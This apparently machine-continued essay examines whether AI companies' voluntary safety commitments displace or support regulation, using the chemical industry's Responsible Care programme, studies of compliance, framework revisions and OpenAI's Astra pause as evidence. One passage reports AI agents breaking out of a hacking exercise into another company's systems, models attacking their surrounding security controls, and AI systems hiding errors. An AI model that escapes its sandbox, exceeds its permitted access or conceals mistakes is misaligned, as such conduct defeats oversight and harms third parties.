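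Voluntary action can also increase support for a law. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) reports two studies of politically contested practices, such as sustainable forestry and keeping hens out of cages. When companies announced changes to their practices, public support for legislation could rise, although the effect varied with people's political orientation. This may be because the announcement draws attention to the issue and suggests that it needs regulating.

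The studies may disagree partly because they asked about different kinds of law. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies had already chosen to do, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules stricter than the voluntary programmes. A promise could easily help the first kind of law and hurt the second. California's Senate Bill 53 mostly belongs to the first kind, because it requires safety frameworks that several companies had already published.

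No published survey experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether AI companies' safety promises change support for regulating them. The environmental results are the best available guide, but they may not apply to AI. Most voters know less about capability thresholds than about pollution, which could make them more willing to trust a company's promises or more suspicious of them.

### What Responsible Care delivered

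In one well-documented case, the American chemical industry made a promise that reassured people more easily than it changed conduct. In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's main trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and required all its members to take part.

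The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Companies had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but could decide by how much. King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed annual assessments of their own companies' progress, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but had not expelled any.

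King and Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members, giving more weight to the more poisonous chemicals. The companies that joined tended to be larger and better known, and to pollute more than others in their part of the industry. After the programme began, non-members started to improve faster, while members kept improving at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have drawn attention to the companies that stayed out.

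Some of their estimates showed members improving more slowly than non-members. The difference lost statistical significance once they allowed for lasting differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying the programme did harm. They were more confident that it had not helped. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and anyone who looked only at that figure could easily have credited Responsible Care.

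This looks like decoupling, as does many governments' ratification of human rights treaties. King and Lenox also described how a shared standard can act as a smoke screen by making the companies that sign it look alike. Without one, companies respond to criticism in different ways, which helps outsiders tell the careful from the careless.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, objected that companies choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members in ways that affect their emissions. To correct for this, they used conditions at a company's other plants, which could influence its decision to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant in question. An early version of their paper found no reduction in pollution relative to output, which they estimated from the number of employees. The published version (2013) estimated that membership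 raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent on average. Results for accidents before outside certification are better, with estimates suggesting that membership prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents a year per hundred plants, depending on the method.

Criticism did help to change the programme. King's research with Lenox played a direct role in improving it, according to a federal government report he cited in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. From 2005, members had to obtain certification from outside auditors. Outsiders compared the industry's conduct with its promise, and the industry accepted closer checks, roughly as the accountability argument would lead us to expect.

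The checks had little measurable effect, however. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Both studies could have missed a small benefit. But an auditor who checks procedures can certify that a company has a waste reduction programme without establishing that it produces less waste. Audits of AI companies could have the same weakness if they check only whether a company followed its own framework. If the framework specifies when development must stop,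 the auditor at least has something more definite to check.

King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that the political scientist Joseph Rees credited with greatly reducing the risk of accidents at American nuclear plants. The institute dealt with fewer companies, which competed less, and a regulator backed it. Twice, the institute shared its assessment of a plant with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

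These studies show that Responsible Care's results fell short of its promises, but they cannot show that it prevented a law. Givel, cited by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, used the trade association's previously confidential documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. Such documents can show what the industry wanted, but not what legislators would have done without the programme.

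The same test would be harder to run on AI companies. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost all firms tend to join a programme at the same time, which leaves researchers with few non-members for comparison. Most of the leading Western AI developers signed the Seoul commitments together. If their safety practices improve, researchers will find it difficult to tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

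### Ethics as a substitute for law

Years before companies published AI safety frameworks, scholars were arguing that voluntary commitments could displace binding rules. In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), Ben Wagner argued that ethics had become an easy alternative to government regulation, one that let companies publish principles and set up advisory boards while avoiding enforceable duties. Companies could also choose the principles that suited them best.

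In the economic model, companies have to hold off a public that might demand a law. Wagner argues that governments that are unable or unwilling to regulate may also welcome a voluntary alternative, because it lets them show that they have responded to a problem. In that case, even a weak promise may be enough to hold off a law.

But Wagner did not want companies to abandon ethical commitments. He proposed minimum standards for them, including independent outside oversight, participation by the people affected and a clear statement of how the commitments relate to existing law. In the White House commitments of 2023, companies partly met the last standard by stating that the commitments were meant to remain in effect until regulation replaced them, but they did much less to provide independent oversight.

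In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), Elettra Bietti accepted that technology companies used the language of ethics to support self-regulation and avoid stricter rules. But Bietti also criticised "ethics bashing", in which some critics reduced ethics to corporate boards and publicity and saw moral argument as an alternative to political action. Bietti replied that moral philosophy is a way of examining what companies and governments do, and that companies' misuse of it does not make it worthless.

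Critics who dismiss every safety promise as public relations give up the standard that Elster's mechanism depends on. Welcoming every promise as progress, however, may help delay legislation. Critics can avoid both mistakes by citing a promise when a company breaks it and continuing to ask for legislation when the company keeps it.

### When a law might do harm

The law's value of 15 in the illustration was an assumption. If legislators misunderstand a technology, a law may be worth much less or even do harm, and a promise that prevents such a law could benefit the public. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) explored this possibility with a mathematical model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*.

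In the model, two developers race to complete a series of steps and win a large prize. At each step, a careful developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. A careless developer pays nothing and moves at a speed s greater than 1, but with probability p a disaster wipes out everything it has gained.

Let p be the probability of disaster and s a careless developer's speed relative to a careful one's. When p is above 1 − 1/(3s), developers learn to be careful without any regulation. When p is below 1 − 1/s, the two developers do better if both are careless, and they learn to be careless. Between these values, they would do better if both were careful, but each is tempted to cut corners. If carelessness makes a developer 50 per cent faster (s = 1.5), this dilemma arises when p is between about 33 and 78 per cent.

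A regulator that penalised all carelessness would slow development even when the risk was low, and it might not know the risk until the technology was in wide use. Han and colleagues therefore let developers decide before the race whether to commit to being careful. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. If a developer then breaks it, either its competitor or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that openly refuses to commit faces no punishment.

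The researchers simulated a population of developers that tended to copy the most successful strategies. When risk was low, most developers openly refused to commit and went ahead quickly. At intermediate risk, the most successful strategy was to commit, keep the commitment and punish anyone who broke it. When risk was high, developers were careful even without a commitment. Compared with punishing all carelessness, the voluntary system reduced unsafe development when this was desirable and interfered less when it was not. However, some developers made the commitment and broke it if punishing a cheat slowed the punisher too much.

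Han and colleagues' paper offers weaker support for existing AI promises than its title might suggest, because they wrote that a voluntary approach needs enforcement to be effective and that the commitments they describe are closer to law than to ordinary voluntary codes. King and Lenox drew a similar conclusion from the chemical industry's record, suggesting that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders.

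The model's boundary for desirable risk-taking also leaves out harm to anyone except the developers, so with s at 1.5, carelessness counts as desirable up to a 33 per cent chance of disaster. Suppose that a disaster also does other people harm worth ten times the prize. If we ignore the small costs and benefits along the way, carelessness is then better overall only when the chance of disaster is below about 3 per cent. A law could still be too strict, but in far fewer cases than the original model implies.

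Han and colleagues' point about honest refusal still holds after this change. When breaking a commitment carries a real penalty, a developer that plans to cut corners has a reason not to sign, so legislators can learn something from who does. A commitment without a penalty attracts careful and careless companies alike, as Responsible Care did, so legislators learn much less from the list of signatories about which companies they need to regulate.

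## Do AI companies keep promises that nobody can force them to keep?

The White House commitments of 2023 carried no penalty for breaking them, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them. This makes them a good test of promises backed by little except reputation. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the sixteen signatories had done what they promised. On average, they found it for about half of the promises.

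### What the companies could show

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 smaller ones, keeping the original wording. A company scored one point for each commitment that its own publications showed it had kept. The researchers left out leaks, press reports and outside analyses, and stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The six highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, which a thief could use to run a model without its maker's safeguards. They averaged 17 per cent on this commitment, and eleven scored zero.

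A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights. The signatories promised to protect their weights but did not promise to publish how, and publishing the details could help an attacker. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they had little to protect. High scores can also mislead, because a company could earn a point for "empowering trust and safety teams" by publicly describing what those teams do, even if executives ignored all their objections to launches.

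The scores are most reliable for the promise to publish reports on new models, because that is a promise to disclose information. If researchers search thoroughly for a report and cannot find one, the company has probably broken its promise. For most of the other commitments, the study measures how much a company has told the public about its conduct, which may differ a good deal from what the company did. The study also excludes some well-known promises that were not in the White House text, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge to use 20 per cent of its computing power for research into controlling superintelligent AI.

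Even a complete record of companies' conduct would not show what their promises achieved. Suppose one company scores 80 per cent and would have scored 75 without signing, while another scores 40 and would have scored 10. The commitments changed the second company's behaviour more, even though it ranks lower. Wang and colleagues recognised this problem and recommended that companies report what they did differently because of their commitments.

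As with the Seoul commitments, there are few non-signatories to compare with the signatories, though researchers could compare the companies' conduct before and after July 2023. The high scorers were also large or well-funded companies that may have tested their models and paid people to report flaws without the commitments. The study is good evidence that companies did not publicly show they had kept many of their promises, but much weaker evidence about whether making the promises improved anything.

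### Promises that are hard to break

A company can also keep its promises by promising very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the commitments in twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18.

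This is a demanding standard for a young industry, and the researchers acknowledged that low scores might be natural at this stage. They also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice already in use among the twelve companies on each criterion. Companies could therefore promise much more by copying one another's existing practices. The room for improvement is especially large on who makes decisions and who checks them, where the best existing practices would score 75 per cent, against a median of 20.

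Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. A company that says it may consider a pause can continue development without breaking its word. The frameworks also often left unclear who had the final say, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity.

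Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had also made their commitments weaker or less specific over time without a clear justification. A company may change a threshold for a good reason, such as discovering that an old test measured the wrong thing, or because its next model is about to cross it. Outsiders will struggle to tell these cases apart unless the company lists and explains its changes.

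The researchers concluded that the frameworks might do more to help companies improve their own risk management than to help outsiders hold them accountable. They scored the written frameworks rather than the companies' conduct, so a company with a vague framework may still behave well.

### When the company rewrites the promise

Here & Now, a public radio programme broadcast across the United States, reported in July 2026 that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety commitments. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) attributes this finding to a third-party review, the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger levels.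 Some now made a pause depend on what their competitors did.

The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers' grades therefore deserve some caution, but their finding about the pause pledges depends much less on their judgement, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a framework.

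The retreat supports a powerful objection to the accountability argument. If a company can rewrite a standard when it becomes inconvenient, critics seem to have nothing to hold it to. The strength of this objection depends on what the company must do before it changes the promise and what happens to the company afterwards.

#### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it may lower its own requirements for a kind of danger if another developer releases a model that poses it without comparable safeguards. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to first confirm rigorously that this has happened. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

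OpenAI reasoned that a rival's release could raise the overall level of danger so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. If attackers can already get help from one model, denying them the same help from another protects fewer people. This argument is reasonable for some dangers, but it is weaker if OpenAI's model is more capable, cheaper or easier to use than the rival's.

The conditions allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a lot. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI requires 80, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards at 10. OpenAI could go down to 11 and still be more protective than its rival. Only its own assessment of the overall risk would prevent this, and the more damage the rival's model was already doing, the more easily OpenAI could conclude that it was adding little risk.

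The clause would not lead to an endless decline, however. If the rival had adopted the same rule, it could not respond by going below 10, because it would have to stay above OpenAI. Companies that followed the rule could not push one another below the level of the least careful company. The duty to acknowledge a change also helps critics, because OpenAI would break a fairly precise promise if it ever lowered its safeguards for this reason without announcing it.

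#### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them. A Future of Life Institute reviewer said the new version replaced a unilateral pause with a "consideration" of pausing that depended on competitors. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

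This resembles the Northmere founder's excuse about keeping a careful company in the lead, and it may well be true. But every company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument. If they all accept it, none will pause, even if each would prefer a general pause to a race.

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The head of Google DeepMind has also said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute noted that these offers applied only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to go first, and the proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide. Because the condition for stopping has not been met, a company that continues development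 is not breaking its promise.

In the Effective Altruism Forum post described earlier, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky defends the new version well against the charge that Anthropic broke its word. But his defense relies on the company's freedom to revise, so it is a poor answer to the objection about standards that a company can rewrite.

#### Does public criticism make up for the freedom to revise?

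Defenders of voluntary commitments can reply that revisions are public. Critics can compare the old and new versions, ask the company for its reasons and treat the change as evidence about its priorities.

Both companies drew criticism. Fortune (2025) reported objections to OpenAI's clause about its rivals and to the company's decision to stop requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation. The article appeared the day after the date on the new framework. OpenAI had itself drawn attention to the clause and published a list of changes with the framework. That was better than the unexplained weakening that Stelling and colleagues found elsewhere.

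The criticism does not seem to have restored either promise. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were still objecting to OpenAI's clause more than a year later. They also urged Anthropic to reverse its revision, but in August 2026 Axios still described Anthropic's commitment to pause as rolled back. The reviewers had given Anthropic's safety framework a B-minus, the highest grade among the nine companies. A company may suffer little from weakening its promise if its competitors' promises are even weaker.

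One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. The retreat may have made further ones easier, as GovAI feared, but it cannot explain all of them, because OpenAI had added its clause ten months earlier. Competition is a more likely common cause, and criticism has not been strong enough to offset it.

The objection is therefore largely right about dangers that a company can see coming, because the company has time to revise its promise, give a respectable reason and absorb a few days of bad publicity. Revising a promise is more awkward when the danger appears suddenly. A company that has just found that its new model crossed a threshold cannot easily move the threshold, since everyone would know why. OpenAI faced roughly this situation in August 2026.

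### The Astra pause

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Under the framework, OpenAI must stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

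On 7 August 2026, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this critical level of cyber capability in Astra, a forthcoming model. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios wrote that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks.

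Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

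OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating, and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It had released the model by 4 September, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

The company seems to have slowed down because of its voluntary promise. It had published a threshold, and it slowed down, at some expense, after its tests suggested that a model had reached that threshold. But other events that summer could also explain the delay.

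#### The agents that broke out

Before the Astra announcement, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately suspended many of the research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume.

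OpenAI later built a test based on the incident, giving models very difficult hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model before Astra, tried to attack those systems in 56 per cent of the tests when it ran without the safeguards used in the public product, while Astra never did. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reports that the company also continued to find problems in other settings, and in September disclosed six more incidents under a new scheme for reporting misaligned behaviour, including cases in which AI systems hid errors.

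The dates suggest that the Hugging Face incident, not the framework, started the training pause. OpenAI wrote about the two-week pause in the past tense on 18 August. If the pause was over by then, it had begun by 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. Axios also reported that OpenAI's staff told a security conference earlier that week that the company was deliberately slowing its research to improve security. *Path to Astra* also places the pause after the incident.

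The pause also went beyond what the framework required for such an incident. If OpenAI found that its safeguards were not working as expected, the 2025 text committed it only to check the information and review the safeguards. In August, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that extended beyond the framework. An unexpected break-in at another company had probably persuaded it that its research systems were unsafe, regardless of what it had promised in 2025.

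#### What the framework added

The framework still seems to have affected how OpenAI handled Astra. After the finding of 7 August, OpenAI monitored every use of the model with tools, including uses outside training and testing, and required its strictest security controls for work on it. The framework also already had a name for what OpenAI had found, "Critical". Without that published level, OpenAI could have described Astra as unusually good at cybersecurity, and few outsiders would have asked whether the company should stop.

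It is less clear that OpenAI did everything it had promised. A strict reader could take "halt further development" to mean stopping all development of Astra, but some training and testing continued under the new controls. OpenAI can reply that the framework required a halt only until the company had specified suitable safeguards, and that it started specifying them at once. In the 2025 text, OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI was still saying it would update the framework.

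The promise was specific enough to start this argument but too vague to settle it. Readers of OpenAI's announcements have to accept the company's account of which work continued and under what controls. An outside body with access to its records could determine this independently.

#### Pressure from outside

OpenAI also had reason to think that the US government would step in if the company did not restrain itself. Earlier that summer, OpenAI had limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). The government had already made Anthropic restrict access to two models because of their cyber capabilities. By August, the administration was designing a process for evaluating models before release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of the Astra delay voluntarily, but a company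 may be more willing to act voluntarily when it expects an order.

OpenAI's promise was also no longer purely voluntary by then. In May, the company had published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), explaining how its practices met new legal requirements in California and the European Union. This document is OpenAI's official safety framework under California law and overlaps with the older safety framework. Some critics have alleged that OpenAI broke the California law in its handling of Astra. The case therefore cannot show what the company would have done without any legal risk.

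OpenAI's restraint also had a commercial side. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regarded sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, and that only a handful of partners would initially receive Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. Announcing that a model may be too good at hacking to release freely also advertises it to companies that want to protect themselves. The announcement may still have been sincere, but this commercial benefit means that OpenAI gave up less than the word "pause" suggests.

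The break-in probably led OpenAI to stop and repair its systems, while the framework probably shaped what it did about Astra and made it harder for the company to keep quiet. Government pressure made delay more attractive in both cases. It is uncertain how much each factor contributed, because most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in attributing the delay to its own caution.

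OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how late it was, and the company did not say how much money the delay cost. A pause of a few weeks followed by a release is also weak evidence of whether OpenAI would hold back a finished model for a year while a rival sold a similar one.

OpenAI held back another model soon afterwards. Hale (2026) reported on 29 September, in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, that the company had withdrawn the planned release of GPT-6.1, which was now likely to be delayed. Pulling an imminent release is a more visible sacrifice than slowing a model with no announced date, but this decision is harder to credit to the framework. If the worries came mainly from customers or officials, OpenAI was responding to people whose support it needed, and might have done the same without a promise.

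## What have journalists, watchdogs and legislators achieved by citing the promises?

OpenAI announced the Astra pause itself. Several times in 2025 and 2026, journalists, campaigners and politicians noticed broken promises that companies had not disclosed, and asked about them. They usually got an explanation or a late document, but seldom a visible change in how the company tested or released its models.

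### Google's missing safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared the release with Google's earlier promises. At the White House in 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on significant new models, and these reports "should include the safety evaluations conducted". Later that year, it promised under a G7 code of conduct to report its models' capabilities and limitations, and it repeated that promise in Seoul. The Seoul signatories also agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" took part in assessing risks.

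On 2 April, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, Gemini's head of product said there was no report yet because the release was "experimental", but TIME noted that Google had already opened the model to all its free users. Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model.

Google published a six-page safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that the company called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". On 28 April, Google added 17 pages of test results and mentioned outside testers without naming them. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to development of the most powerful AI, compiled the dates in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* and took the complaint to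 politicians.

On 29 August, 60 members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to set a timetable for future safety reports, and to say who had tested each model and when. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. But it also told TIME it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, and to outside firms including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The institute had received the model only after its release.

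That admission was probably the most useful thing the campaign obtained. It answered a question Google had avoided in April, and the public learned that the British government had not tested this model before people began using it.

The promise made the campaign much easier. Few of the signatories could have judged whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe, and experts might have disagreed about it for months, but they only had to ask whether Google had kept its promise. Desmond Swayne, a Conservative, and Siân Berry, a Green, could sign the same letter without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

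Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text gave a deadline for reporting on a new model, so some people who follow the companies closely doubted that Google had broken its word. Their reading is defensible, but a safety report is most useful when people start using the model, and most readers of the promise would have expected one then.

PauseAI thought Google had broken the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, and the letter of its promise to explain how governments were involved. The second charge is stronger, because the Seoul text lets companies withhold sensitive commercial information when they describe how they are carrying out most of the commitments, but not the one about outside involvement. Giving the institute the model late is harder to call a breach, because the signatories had agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

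### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework had a deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. According to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and xAI published frameworks as the summit opened, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind updated theirs. No law set that date, so the timing is good evidence that the promise affected at least when companies published.

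Citing the promises did not get every signatory to produce a framework. METR counted twelve companies with frameworks in March 2025, out of twenty that had signed by then, and listed the same twelve in December. Six of the original sixteen signatories were missing from both lists: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Two later signatories, MiniMax and 01.ai, were also missing from both.

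The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, published a tracker in February and said that most of the original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. Mistral still had no framework on METR's list ten months later.

xAI had published only a draft. The draft covered future models that were not yet in development and did not specify how the company would choose and apply safeguards, according to All Global News, which drew on the Midas Project's criticism. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months, but let its deadline of 10 May pass without an announcement. The Midas Project noticed, and Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported the lapse three days after the deadline.

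In July 2025, xAI released a new model, Grok 4, without a safety report. The company had never joined the White House commitments, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, so critics had to rely on its more general promise in Seoul to disclose what its models could do. xAI now has a full framework, and the current version took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026). California law required one by then, so the current document is weak evidence that the promise or the criticism worked.

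### Did Google change?

Google handled its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, differently, publishing a safety report when it released the model in November 2025. The Stack linked to the report in its launch coverage. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode had tested the model. The UK AI Security Institute also seems to have received it before release, since a parliamentary question in January 2026 was worded as if it had.

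This is the best candidate for a change in conduct, and it fits two of the letter's three demands fairly well. But the letter may not have caused it. Google had faced months of criticism before the politicians wrote, and European law had also changed. The EU's AI Act requires documentation for every general-purpose model on the market (TNW, 2026). A company that must prepare such documents anyway gives up less by publishing a safety report on time, although that requirement does not explain why Google would name its testers.

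The new report also left out a good deal. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes outside tests in several areas but attributes them to unnamed "third party evaluator(s)". In *Gemini 3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google said the model tried to manipulate people more often than its predecessor but did not say how often. Google also tested its safeguards against attack but did not publish the results. The politicians had complained mainly about timing and testers, and a company can fix both without disclosing much more about the danger.

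Prompt publication did not become a fixed rule either. In early 2026, Google released an upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses extra computation on hard problems, without publishing safety results. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, publicly asked where they were. After correcting an earlier statement, Google said that its framework did not require a new assessment, but that it had run extra tests and would share them. It later reported that the mode looked no more dangerous than the underlying model after accounting for the added cost of using it.

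Google DeepMind had written in the Gemini 3 report that it reassessed later versions if they showed "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The upgraded Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent on a well-known reasoning test, more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's score. Critics could reasonably call that a material increase. Google, which makes that judgement under its own framework, could reply that a high score on one test need not make a model more dangerous.

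The legislator who asked the January question also tried to apply the standard to other companies, asking the British government whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Legislators can compel a minister to respond but not to be informative, and they have no similar power over a company that prefers not to answer a letter. To learn whether the institute received the models, the public still depends on the companies to volunteer what they promised in Seoul to explain.

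### Loose words and hidden facts

Critics had met the same two obstacles in 2024, a year before the Gemini dispute. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta, which had promised to reward outsiders for finding flaws, ran reward schemes that excluded important problems, such as getting a model to help with misuse. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed the companies' safety work, thought even these schemes arguably complied, because the promise did not specify which flaws they had to cover.

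The precise wording of a promise sometimes helps the company. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model". The White House promise covered only models more powerful than the best already available, and OpenAI's reasoning models did better than GPT-4.1 on many tests. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose risks it had assessed. Kahn and Nolan observed that nobody outside the company could tell whether the improvement had pushed GPT-4.1 over one of OpenAI's danger thresholds.

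Critics often lacked the facts about promises to test models. Grant Fergusson, of the digital rights group EPIC, told Transformer that outsiders knew neither the results of the companies' red-teaming nor exactly what they were testing for. The Washington Post learned only through a whistleblower that OpenAI had rushed its tests of GPT-4o. Direct questions occasionally help. When asked about the White House promise to test whether models could copy themselves, Meta conceded that it did not test for this specifically, but said it tested for autonomous hacking skills, which might be a precursor.

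Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was a visible breach, but it didn't reveal whether Google had also released the model too early. Kevin Bankston, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, suggested that Google might have released it before finishing the safety tests, or might have finished them and held back the results until the full launch. The first would be much worse, but the report would have been missing in either case.

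### What the complaints produced

The outcomes of these cases fall into five groups, and some cases belong in more than one.

| Outcome | Examples |
|---|---|
| No reply | xAI let its May 2025 deadline pass in silence; Google did not answer Fortune's question about government testing |
| An explanation | Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental; OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model; Meta described its substitute for self-replication tests |
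| A late document | Google published its first Gemini 2.5 Pro report after 22 days and released the Deep Think results after criticism |
| Changed conduct | Google published a safety report with Gemini 3 Pro and apparently gave the UK institute earlier access |
| A formal proceeding | None against a company; one parliamentary question, addressed to a minister |

An explanation is useful because critics can challenge it. Once Google had said that "experimental" releases did not need a report, the parliamentarians could attack that definition, and Google would have found it awkward to use the same excuse for Gemini 3. A late report is also useful, but it cannot help anyone decide whether to use the model in the weeks before it appears. Google might also have published its report in April even if nobody had complained, since it had told Fortune on 2 April that one was coming.

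The row is empty partly because critics were citing the Seoul and White House commitments, and no official body had the job of hearing complaints about either. The Midas Project has since alleged breaches of California's AI safety law, but that kind of complaint relies on a statute as well as a promise.

### Who has time to check?

When the companies signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, Stein-Perlman said that people paid almost no attention to what existing safety frameworks said or whether companies followed them. Public discussion mostly distinguished companies with a plan from those without one, so a company could get as much credit for a weak plan as for a strong one.

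More people now read the plans. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* collects the published frameworks, and researchers have scored both the frameworks' contents and the companies' compliance with the White House promises. Some readers scrutinize the exact wording. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the assessors gave Google no credit for describing how it acquired training data because the words "for example" left unclear whether its list was complete.

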